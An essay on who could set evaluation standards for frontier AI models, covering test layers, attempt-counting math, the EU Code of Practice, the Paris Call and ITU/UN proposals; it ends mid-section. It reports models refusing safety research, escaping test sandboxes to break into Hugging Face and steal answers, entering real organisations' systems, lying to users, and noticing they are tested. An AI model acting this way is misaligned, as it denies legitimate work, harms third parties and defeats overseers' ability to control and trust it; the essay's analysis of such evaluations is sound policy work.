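# Can a body of labs, states and civil society set evaluation standards for frontier AI models?

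## What an evaluation standard decides, and who writes them now

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time, though people disagree about where that line falls. A handful of companies, usually called labs, develop these models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Before a lab releases a model, it normally runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, a lab may make a model decline certain tasks for the general public if evaluations show it is very good at hacking or biology, and may postpone the release if they show it lies.

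No single body decides how to test frontier AI models, which results are too dangerous, or what a lab must do after a bad result. Whether a body of labs, states and civil society could make these decisions depends a good deal on which one is involved.

### What the tests look for

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's testing body. One of its capability tests, The Last Ones, requires an AI model to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, compared with 16 for the next best model. Such scores go out of date quickly. By September, OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra had reached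 an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyber challenges, up from 27% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security firm Irregular.

Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do when it has a choice. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues put four frontier models in the role of coding assistants inside an AI lab and watched for attempts to sabotage safety research. They confirmed none, though two of Anthropic's models often refused safety-related work. Results like this are in doubt because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that labs are losing the ability to test models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

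In a safeguard test, testers act as attackers and try to get a model to give help that its safeguards should block. By December 2025, AISI had found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system it tested, although the safeguards worked better on some models than on others.

### Four layers of a standard

An evaluation standard is an agreed document on how to run and report tests like these. Some standards also specify which results are too dangerous and what must happen when a model produces them. Dividing a standard into four layers makes it easier to see who should write each part: terms and reporting, test procedures, thresholds, and consequences.

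The modest layer of a standard covers terms and reporting, meaning how words are defined and what a tester must disclose. Even the word "evaluation" is unsettled. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government test institutes, defines it as a set of tasks that a tester puts to a model. A footnote adds that others use "benchmark" for the single test and "evaluation" for the whole exercise. On disclosure, several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a list of minimum operating conditions with questions about the circumstances of a test and conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, completed an AEF-1 disclosure after examining OpenAI's Astra model. NPR reported that the disclosure showed SecureBio had four business days, while AEF-1 says an independent evaluation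 often needs 20 or more. The disclosure did not get SecureBio more time, but readers of its results can now see how little it had.

A test procedure is the part of a standard that sets how to run and score a test, including details such as how many attempts the model gets, how much computing it may use, and whether its safeguards are on. These details can change the result substantially. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about 2 hours, with 80% reliability. With a limit of 50 million tokens, the estimate rose to about 14 hours. Other rules guard against error. The Network tells testers to tune their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, and calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

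A threshold is the result at which a model counts as too risky without further safeguards. Labs set their own, and the wording differs a lot. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three labs' approaches to cyber thresholds. A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it helps enough with serious attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model is able to do, such as automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no cyber threshold. The same model can therefore reach OpenAI's threshold without reaching Google DeepMind's.

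Consequences are what must follow once a model crosses a threshold: added safeguards, delay, or a ban on release. The labs' own rules also vary here. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the labs' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes how some published safety frameworks call for a fixed set of safeguards, while others call for a second assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to meet the company's own standard. Internal tests had found it adept at lying to users. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) calls the cancellation a rare instance of a developer halting a release for safety reasons.

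### One model, two verdicts

Suppose a standard contains 100 tasks, and a model that solves at least half of them needs more safeguards before release. The model being tested has a 40% chance of solving each task on each try.

One tester gives it a single attempt per task. It solves about 40, and the tester reports a model below the threshold. Another tester gives it two independent attempts and counts the task as solved if either succeeds. Now the model fails a task only by failing twice, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Its expected score is

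1 − 0.6² = 0.64

and the tester reports 64%, well over the line. Both testers are honest and neither has made a mistake. (The more generous scoring rule is common enough to have a name, pass@k, and *Don’t Pass@𝑘* defines it as the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts.)

A good reporting rule would require each report to state the number of attempts, which would make the cause of the dispute easy to find but would not settle it. The test procedure settles it by fixing the number of attempts and the scoring rule for everybody. But the procedure doesn't determine whether the threshold should be 30%, 50% or 80%. Whoever wrote the threshold chose 50%.

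The procedure and the threshold are also less separate than they look. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, the people in charge of the procedure can change which models reach it by allowing two attempts per task instead of one. A model with success rate p on each attempt then reaches the threshold when 1 − (1 − p)² = 0.5, which gives p = 1 − √0.5, or about 29%. The rule now catches models that solve 29% of the tasks on the first try, where it used to catch only those that solved at least half. A committee that regards its work as purely technical can therefore make the rule much stricter, or loosen it again by going back to one attempt, without changing the threshold.

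There is also no fixed way to convert one score into the other. A second attempt can raise a model's score from 40% to at most 64%, and only if every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves the same 40 tasks and never the other 60, a second attempt adds nothing. If it has an 80% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, it scores 40% with one attempt and 48% with two, and the testers agree.

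The right number of attempts depends on the danger being tested for, so choosing a procedure involves a judgement about which dangers to worry about. A criminal who can easily retry needs the model to succeed only once. If a failed attempt would alert the defenders, the single-attempt success rate is more informative.

Disagreements like the one between the two testers also arise with real results. Claude Mythos Preview's ten runs on The Last Ones support the statements that it solved the test at least once, that it succeeds 30% of the time, and that it gets 69% of the way through on average. With a 50% threshold, the first and third count as passing and the second as failing. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of repeated attempts across six models and five benchmarks. Models could resubmit an answer up to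 999 times within a run and got credit if any submission was correct. Compared with the first submission alone, scores rose by 6.4 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, and by 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. Because the model can see its earlier answers, the attempts are not independent and the formula above does not apply directly. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the tester told the model whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 without that feedback.

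### Where coordination turns into rule-making

Setting standards for terms, reporting and procedures is like agreeing on a unit of measurement. Most testers benefit from a common convention, whichever one they choose, and experiments can settle much of what they still dispute. For example, if a model's score is still rising when the computing budget runs out, the budget was too small to show what the model can do.

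An experiment may show that a model makes some attack more likely, but setting a threshold also requires judging how much extra likelihood people should accept, and for what benefit, which the experiment cannot settle. In aviation, failures that prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this figure with the capability thresholds that frontier AI mostly relies on. Some researchers have proposed that the public should have a say in the figures for AI, for instance through panels of the affected groups.

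Anterola and colleagues went about as far as anyone could in calculating a risk threshold. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and by the harm of a success. They do this with and without AI, then add up the differences across attack types. They acknowledge that many of the inputs for cyber attacks are their own illustrative guesses, and they found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a number. Better data would help with both problems, but someone would still have to decide how much expected harm is too much. For a benchmark, they use a limit set by legislators. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over a billion dollars in damage.

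Setting consequences is the clearest case of rule-making, because it imposes losses. A delay, for example, costs the lab money and may let a competitor take the lead. A lab that loses out under a rule will ask who had the right to make it, and a better measurement won't settle that question.

### Who writes the rules in late 2026

The labs write most evaluation standards, in all four layers. They largely control what gets assessed, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how to read the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, they promised to set out thresholds for intolerable risk, and each then wrote its own. The labs often rely on private internal tests, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so outsiders have trouble verifying whether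 a model has crossed a threshold.

Government test institutes run their own tests and publish voluntary guidance, nearly all of it on terms, reporting and procedures. In January 2026 NIST, the American standards agency, issued a draft on benchmark testing, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". The Network's July guidance covers automated tests, mostly of capability. It leaves out safeguard tests, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results, which is where thresholds would apply. Formal standards committees move more slowly, and NIST has been drafting a testing framework meant to fit alongside their standards. Legislatures have defined catastrophic harm in laws such as SB 53, but as of late September 2026 no law required labs to let third parties test their models.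 The standards public bodies have written so far are therefore mostly voluntary and technical, and the labs set the rest.

Events in the summer of 2026 made that arrangement look inadequate. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models being tested for hacking ability had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment, reached the internet, and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the solutions to the test. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, although the models had been told there was none. AISI reported an incident in its own cyber tests, and by the end of September Google and Meta had confirmed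 containment failures. Calls for common rules followed. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted mandatory independent testing and international cooperation, as TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* reported, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the labs to coordinate on safety standards.

Most people who want a common rule-maker have one of three existing kinds of organisation in mind. In a multistakeholder body, companies, governments and civil society all take part in decisions, not just consultations. The standard example is ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses. A multilateral body is founded on a treaty, and its member states make the decisions, as in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. A self-regulatory organisation is a private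 body, funded by an industry, that writes and enforces the industry's rules, usually under a public supervisor. FINRA does this for American securities brokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Another option, which needs no new organisation, is to let the government test institutes and standards committees continue with the technical layers and see how much they achieve.

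## The case for a body of labs, states and civil society

People who want labs, governments and civil society to write evaluation standards together start from what each group has. The labs have the models and many of the people who know how to test them. Governments can make a rule binding. Everybody else bears much of the risk and has little say in it. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

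1. Labs hold the models and much of the knowledge that good tests require.
2. States hold the authority to bind the labs, along with some knowledge the labs lack, such as classified information about weapons.
3. The public bears the risk, and that includes people in countries with no lab and no power over one.
4. A standard is credible only if its tests measure the right things, the labs follow it, and the people at risk have good reason to trust it.
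5. None of the three groups can meet all of those conditions alone.
6. So the three should set the standards together, in a body where each has a share in the decisions.

Step 4 is why people who hold this view think a good standard isn't enough. If a lab wrote an excellent test for its own models, outsiders would still wonder whether it had picked one it expected to pass. A government could write an equally good test, but labs in other countries could ignore it.

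The argument predates frontier AI and comes from internet governance. At a United Nations summit in 2005, governments adopted the Tunis Agenda, which assigns internet governance to "governments, the private sector and civil society, in their respective roles". The same summit created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting open to all three groups, as a "non-binding process". Supporters therefore tend to cite ICANN, where such groups make decisions.

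Signatories of AI declarations have used the same language. At a Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries recognised "the need for inclusive multistakeholder dialogues and cooperation on AI governance", in a statement posted by the Prime Minister of Canada. The United States and Britain declined to sign. In November 2026, the signatories of a second Paris text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), endorsed something close to step 5. They agreed that no actor, "be it a State, a company or an international organization", can manage all the risks of frontier models alone.

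Neither group of signatories committed to step 6. They endorsed dialogue and cooperation, which companies and governments can keep up for years without sharing a decision. Some scholars of internet governance are also cautious about that step. In *Thinking Clearly about Multistakeholder Internet Governance* (2013), Laura DeNardis and Mark Raymond argue that the multistakeholder form isn't valuable in itself, and that people should choose the arrangement that suits each function. On that view, a shared body might suit test procedures but not thresholds, or the reverse.

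The move from step 5 to step 6 is also the easiest part of the argument to resist, because a regulator that lacks knowledge can ask for it. A government could take evidence from labs and then decide by itself, as a court hears expert witnesses without giving them seats on the jury. Supporters answer that if a regulator only takes evidence, it learns what each lab chooses to submit, while people who have to draft a rule together expose each other's weak arguments. They add that labs may be readier to follow a rule they helped write. Both claims are about how people behave, so the European Union's attempt at joint drafting in 2024 and 2025 ought to tell us something about them.

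### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Few such protocols existed for frontier models, and formal European standards were not due until August 2027 or later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. Until then, developers can show that they are obeying the law by signing and following the voluntary Code of Practice.

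The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened the drafting of the code of practice with an online plenary on 30 September 2024. The Commission counted nearly 1,000 participants, including many professional organisations. Thirteen independent experts wrote the text as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI researcher, chaired one of the groups on safety. Participants commented on each draft, and the chairs then revised it. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs described their meetings with member states and the European Parliament and asked for written comments by 30 March, 19 days after publication.

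Participants did not have an equal voice. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes three ways to contribute: asking to be one of ten preselected speakers at a meeting, sending questions through an online form, or filling in a questionnaire. If the thousand participants had been spread evenly over the four groups, ten speakers would have been 4% of each group's 250 members. The European Commission also held separate workshops for model providers alongside the working groups. In April 2025 two organisations that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the large technology companies privileged access to the chairs.

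The complaint is fair, but the argument for a shared body makes the problem hard to avoid. If labs deserve a place because they know the most about their models, drafters have a reason to listen to them most, and the people with the least technical knowledge will tend to get the least time. Not everyone outside the labs felt shut out. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* describes how the nonprofit, whose members include both companies and civil-society groups, contributed to all four working groups and sent written comments on several drafts. That takes staff, though, and many small organisations have none to spare.

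The Commission received the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. On evaluations the chapter is fairly detailed. Developers must test for four named dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over a model
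- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people

Developers must draw out a model's abilities thoroughly enough to avoid underestimating them, and must guard against the model deliberately doing badly on a test. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed, or they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Developers report their results to the AI Office.

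Those rules belong to the reporting and procedure layers of a standard. For thresholds, the chapter lets each developer define its own levels of risk, mostly in terms of what a model can do, and decide which levels are acceptable. The developer has to justify the choice, make the levels measurable, and not release a model whose risks fail its own criteria. So the drafters settled much about how to test and what a developer must do after a bad result, but left each company to decide what counts as a bad result, as the labs were already doing.

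The first draft, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that developers should assess. By the third draft, the chairs had moved it to a list of additional risks that developers could consider, and civil-society groups objected. One defence of the change is that the Act ties systemic risk to the abilities of the most capable models, and much weaker systems can discriminate too. The part for the most capable models also shrank, from 16 commitments in the third draft to 10 in the final text, partly because the chairs merged several commitments. Independent outside assessment, for instance, had its own commitment in the third draft and became part of the rules on evaluations in the final text.

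The timing does look bad for the drafters. MediaLaws reports that the chairs paused after heavy criticism of the third draft, and that consultations with providers took place before the final text came out. Outsiders can't tell how much of the final text came from those consultations rather than from ordinary editing.

IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reported that technology companies found the Code too restrictive, while civil-society critics found it too deferential to the companies. Companies had also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it refused.

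Most of the leading Western labs signed anyway. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and has to show by other means that it complies with the rest of the law. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, are not on the list.

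The Code is good evidence that independent experts can turn comments from a thousand people, including direct competitors, into a detailed text on evaluations within about ten months, and that most of the big labs will then sign it. It is much weaker evidence for step 6 of the argument, because labs and civil society could comment but had no vote. The chairs decided on the text, and the Commission then judged whether it was adequate.

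The signatures also don't show what the same labs would sign if refusing had no consequences, because developers had to meet the Act's requirements whether they signed or not. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. If the drafting had failed, the Act would have let the Commission write common rules itself. A lab that disliked the Code therefore had to choose between signing it, proving its compliance some other way, and perhaps facing rules in which it had less of a say.

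### The Paris Call

A declaration from November 2026 comes closer to testing that. On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 people in Paris and by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, Bengio's AI safety organisation. The declaration stayed open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's version, a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and all the civil-society groups.

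Policymakers, researchers and developers promised to establish "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models". Common technical standards and testing tools would support it, particularly for cyber attacks, chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to build a public repository that might hold test protocols and results. They think the Network of government test institutes could help make results comparable across countries. The developers also committed to mechanisms to shut down models they control, including during training and internal use.

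The promise on outside testing is weaker. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A lab that already gives outside evaluators four days of access, as OpenAI gave SecureBio, could keep that promise without changing anything. The text doesn't mention thresholds. The signatories commit to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the power to make binding rules stays with each state and none of it passes to a shared body.

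Civil society also has a small role in the declaration. In it, "policy makers, researchers and developers" commit to building the common framework. It mentions citizens as people to protect, and whistleblowers as people who should be able to raise concerns without retaliation. Four organisations signed the declaration, but its text gives little support to the third premise, that the public bears the risk and so should share in the decisions.

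Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States did not sign, although its Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, and that China, Google and Meta also stayed out. Google's absence is more telling than Meta's because Google had signed the EU Code, which is more demanding. The obvious difference is the legal pressure behind the Code, though Google may have had other reasons. Seven of the ten companies on the Canadian list had already signed the Code. The other three, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia, are not among the labs building the most capable models, so the Call brought in no major lab that had not already signed the Code.

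Critics attacked the declaration within a day or so. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc noted it contains no shared limits on risk. The French presidency announced neither a timetable nor penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit doubted the commitments could do much without the two countries leading the race. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, supported the content. "This is what we need", he said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, but he predicted it would fail without regulators to follow it up.

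A defender could answer that the declaration was never meant to be the standard, since governments and companies often agree on a general text first and work out the details later. That may happen here, but the signatories set no date for the details, so nobody can say when the Call will have failed. Even one supporter, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the meeting that states could take different approaches to overseeing models, which is hard to reconcile with a common framework.

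### Does joint drafting sink to the least willing lab?

The objection that worries supporters most is that a text everyone must accept can be no stricter than the least willing participant will allow. Suppose five labs are negotiating how many working days outside evaluators should get with a new model, and they would accept at most 5, 10, 20, 20 and 30 days before walking away. If all five must agree, the standard is 5 days, and evaluators get 25 days of testing in total (5 × 5). If an independent drafter instead sets the standard at 20 days, two labs leave, but the three that sign give evaluators 60 days in total (3 × 20).

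Which outcome is better depends on who leaves. If the lab that would accept only 5 days has the most dangerous model, a weak rule that covers it may be better than a strong one that doesn't. Supporters of joint drafting can fairly say that critics tend to compare a shared standard with an ideal one, when for much of this work the realistic alternative is each lab writing its own. A shared minimum also doesn't stop anyone from doing more.

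Supporters' best reply is that the parties can draft a text together without all having to agree on it. Someone independent can write it, as the EU's chairs did, and outside pressure can make refusing it less attractive. Suppose a law did this, so that each lab in the example would accept ten more days than before, making their limits 15, 20, 30, 30 and 40 days. Four of the five labs would then sign the 20-day text. Even a text that all five would sign would rise from 5 days to 15.

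The Code resembles that last case. If it had contained only what every lab would accept, Meta would presumably have signed it, and xAI would have signed all of it. The final safety chapter also requires outside evaluation and reports to a regulator, which not all the labs had committed to before. On the other hand, the drafts changed as the objection predicts. Discrimination was dropped from the required list, the number of commitments fell, and the last round of consultation was with providers. Those changes are consistent with industry pressure but don't prove it, for the reasons already given. xAI's choice is evidence for both sides, because it rejected the rest of the Code but accepted the safety chapter. Overall, the Code seems to have been somewhat diluted but still went further than the least willing lab wanted.

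The Paris Call fits the objection better. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Seven weeks later, the Paris Call, which companies also signed, said only that labs should support testing by outsiders where appropriate. The text that needed the labs' signatures was the weaker one, though the comparison is imperfect because the two lists of countries differ, and governments with no major lab of their own lose little by demanding tests of other countries' labs.

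The objection is strongest on thresholds. A common test method suits most labs, but each has a reason to resist any threshold its next model might cross. Under the Code, each developer sets its own thresholds, even though a law backed the drafters. The Paris signatories, who had no such backing, didn't mention thresholds.

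## The case for a treaty-based body such as ITU

Since the labs are reluctant to agree to thresholds, governments could set the rules for frontier models by treaty instead of asking the labs to sign. The labs would then have to follow the rules much as they follow tax law.

Supporters of a treaty-based body usually start with enforcement. Only a state can fine a company or ban its product, whereas a lab that leaves a voluntary body can carry on as before. A model built in one country can also do serious damage in another, and without a treaty the second country has no formal say in how the first one tests it. Supporters also object that when companies share in a body's decisions, they help write the rules that are supposed to restrain them.

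When Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in November 2026, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, argued that only governments willing to regulate can rein in the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in the same conversation that power was moving from states to a small number of companies, and that institutions like the UN were "today not adequately equipped" for this shift.

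Governments have conflicts of interest too, though. A state that relies on a leading lab for growth or military strength has a reason to want lenient rules for it, and its diplomats would help draft the treaty. Replacing companies with states therefore removes only one route to capture. The argument from enforcement doesn't have this problem, and most of the case for a treaty body rests on it.

### An IAEA for AI

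The most often cited model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states don't divert nuclear material into weapons. In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need a similar body for superintelligence, with the power to inspect systems and test them against safety standards. Guterres spoke favourably of the idea a few weeks later. In September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a new organisation of this kind within the UN, according to a Greek report, enikos.gr's *AI*. He added that governments should leave the question open so that nobody rejects the plan just because it involves the UN.

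The comparison with the IAEA is of limited help because the agency's inspectors check amounts of physical material. A state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has, and the agency checks the declaration, treating 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough that someone might make a bomb. An AI model has no comparable quantity to check. Its owner can copy it onto a few drives, and its score on a dangerous task depends on how the test is run. Advanced chips are easier to count, so some treaty proposals focus on computing power and leave the behaviour of models for later.

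Evaluating a model is closer to judging whether a reactor is safe. The IAEA does that too, but its safety standards are mostly advice that governments can adopt or not, and its review teams visit power stations by invitation. If governments copied the whole agency for AI, they might end up with strict inspections of chips and voluntary standards for evaluation.

The strict nuclear inspection regime applies to countries that have promised not to build a bomb, while the five nuclear-weapon states recognised in the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty accept inspections only at sites they offer. Frontier AI also differs in this respect, because the countries that most need inspecting, the United States and China, already have the technology.

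*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes a design intended to avoid some of these problems. An international AI organisation would certify countries rather than test models or license labs. It would check that each country's regulator holds its labs to minimum standards, and member states would refuse imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries. The design borrows from bodies such as the UN's aviation agency, which audits how well governments oversee their airlines. International inspectors would not need access to models, because the home country's regulator would have it. The design depends on enough large markets joining for exclusion to hurt.

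### What ITU does with AI

Founding a new agency takes years, so an existing one might be a better choice if it could do the work. The International Telecommunication Union began in 1865 to coordinate telegraph signals and became part of the UN system in 1949 (Alexander, 2026, *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*). It manages the sharing of radio spectrum and satellite orbits. Companies and universities can join, but only member states vote at its top conference.

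ITU's standardisation sector publishes technical standards called Recommendations. They are voluntary unless a government writes them into law, but many are widely adopted anyway. One defines the format of the certificates that let a browser confirm a website's identity, and software makers follow it because a browser that read certificates differently could not confirm those identities. Labs have less of this incentive to follow an evaluation standard, because a model runs just as well however its maker tested it. Testers might adopt an ITU standard on terms or procedures so they can compare results, but labs would have no such reason to adopt a threshold.

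Testing frontier models is also not part of ITU's job at present. Governments set out its AI work in *Resolution 214* (2022), which they adopted in Bucharest a few weeks before ChatGPT came out. They told ITU to continue its work on "AI related to telecommunications/ICTs" (information and communication technologies) and to stay within its mandate. In practice, that meant building networks good enough to support AI and using AI to run networks more efficiently. The resolution contains nothing on evaluating models or on safety. It lists other organisations already writing AI standards, including the joint committee of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies.

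ITU's AI work has grown since then. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, which the Secretary-General sent to the agency's governing council in 2026, groups this work into three pillars, one of them standards and policy, and mentions a request for more money. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that member states also agreed on an Egyptian proposal for technical help to developing countries, after Egypt dealt with objections from several regions. This work is useful to countries that want to use AI, but it has little to do with testing whether a new model can plan a cyber attack.

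### What governments decided in Doha

ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, which sets the agency's work every four years, met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 179 of the 194 member states attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the formal record of the conference's decisions. AI came first in the list of agreed priorities that IT-Online published from the closing announcement. Governments agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", to help developing countries build skills, and to support "international AI standards and best practices for more efficient, resilient" communications technologies.

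Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) called this an expansion of ITU's work on AI. The size of the expansion depends on whether "international AI standards" means only standards that make networks more efficient and resilient. If it does, ITU has more work in the same field. If it doesn't, ITU could try to write rules for testing models. The resolution itself would probably settle the matter, but ITU restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users when it posted them on 27 November, so outsiders can't yet compare the new wording with the old. The narrow reading is more likely, because the announcement doesn't mention frontier models, and a decision to have ITU evaluate them would have been the biggest news of the conference.

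Some member states want ITU more involved in the internet. Their best argument is that nearly every country belongs to ITU, while a small country may have nobody to send to the many private standards groups. Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) accepts ITU studies on AI as long as they are "scoped to ITU's technical remit" and don't duplicate work elsewhere. The nonprofit, which campaigns for an open internet, fears that a wider mandate would move decisions out of bodies where engineers, companies and civil society take part and into one where they mostly watch.

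Alexander, who ran the US government's handover of its supervision of ICANN, thinks democracies' open fights with Russia and China over the internet are fading. The CircleID report is more cautious because the announcement doesn't explain how the conference resolved the disputed proposals.

### The UN's own track

The more ambitious plans for frontier AI have come from UN headquarters in New York. In 2024 UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which proposed a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting on AI governance, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set up both (dpa-AFX, *UN Pushing For Global Consensus On Setting The Rules For AI*, 2026). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and published its first preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and civil society. When it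 launched, Guterres promised that "every country will have a seat at the table of AI" (United Nations, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Offers Platform to Build Safe Systems*).

Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can make rules. The General Assembly asked the panel for reports that inform policy without prescribing it, and the Dialogue is a forum for discussion. Still, the panel's advice has become more pointed. On 21 September it published a report on the break-in at Hugging Face, warning that traditional ways of assuring safety were failing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*. The experts recommended several layers of protection, as in aviation and nuclear power, including limits on the tools that AI agents can use and a way to cut off an agent that behaves dangerously.

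On the same day, Finland and Norway launched the joint statement in which 21 countries and the EU called for stronger oversight of frontier models. (Reports count 20, 21 or 22 countries because the statement stayed open for signature.) The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. They want mandatory testing and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also said UN members should explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

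That last clause would put thresholds in an international standard, but crossing one would only trigger a meeting of states. The signatories put off deciding what the states would then do and whether the lab could release its model in the meantime. They also asked UN members only to "explore" the idea, so a government could sign without being sure it wanted the institution.

Two days later the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked governments for something similar. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told a Security Council meeting that the world needed common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Dario Amodei wanted evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models. Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's panel, asked for a shared way to define and report AI incidents.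 The UN had a direct interest in incident reporting. Arete News reported that OpenAI had notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times, and that the agency called for mandatory reporting.

On 23 November, at the Barbados summit, Guterres asked member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, and said he would press his successor on the matter. He suggested that countries start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to HeadTopics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*. He also asked for comparable assessments and common terminology, as WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reported, and for help so that countries could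 test AI in their local conditions. Most of these proposals concern the layers of an evaluation standard where agreement is easiest.

### Washington and Beijing

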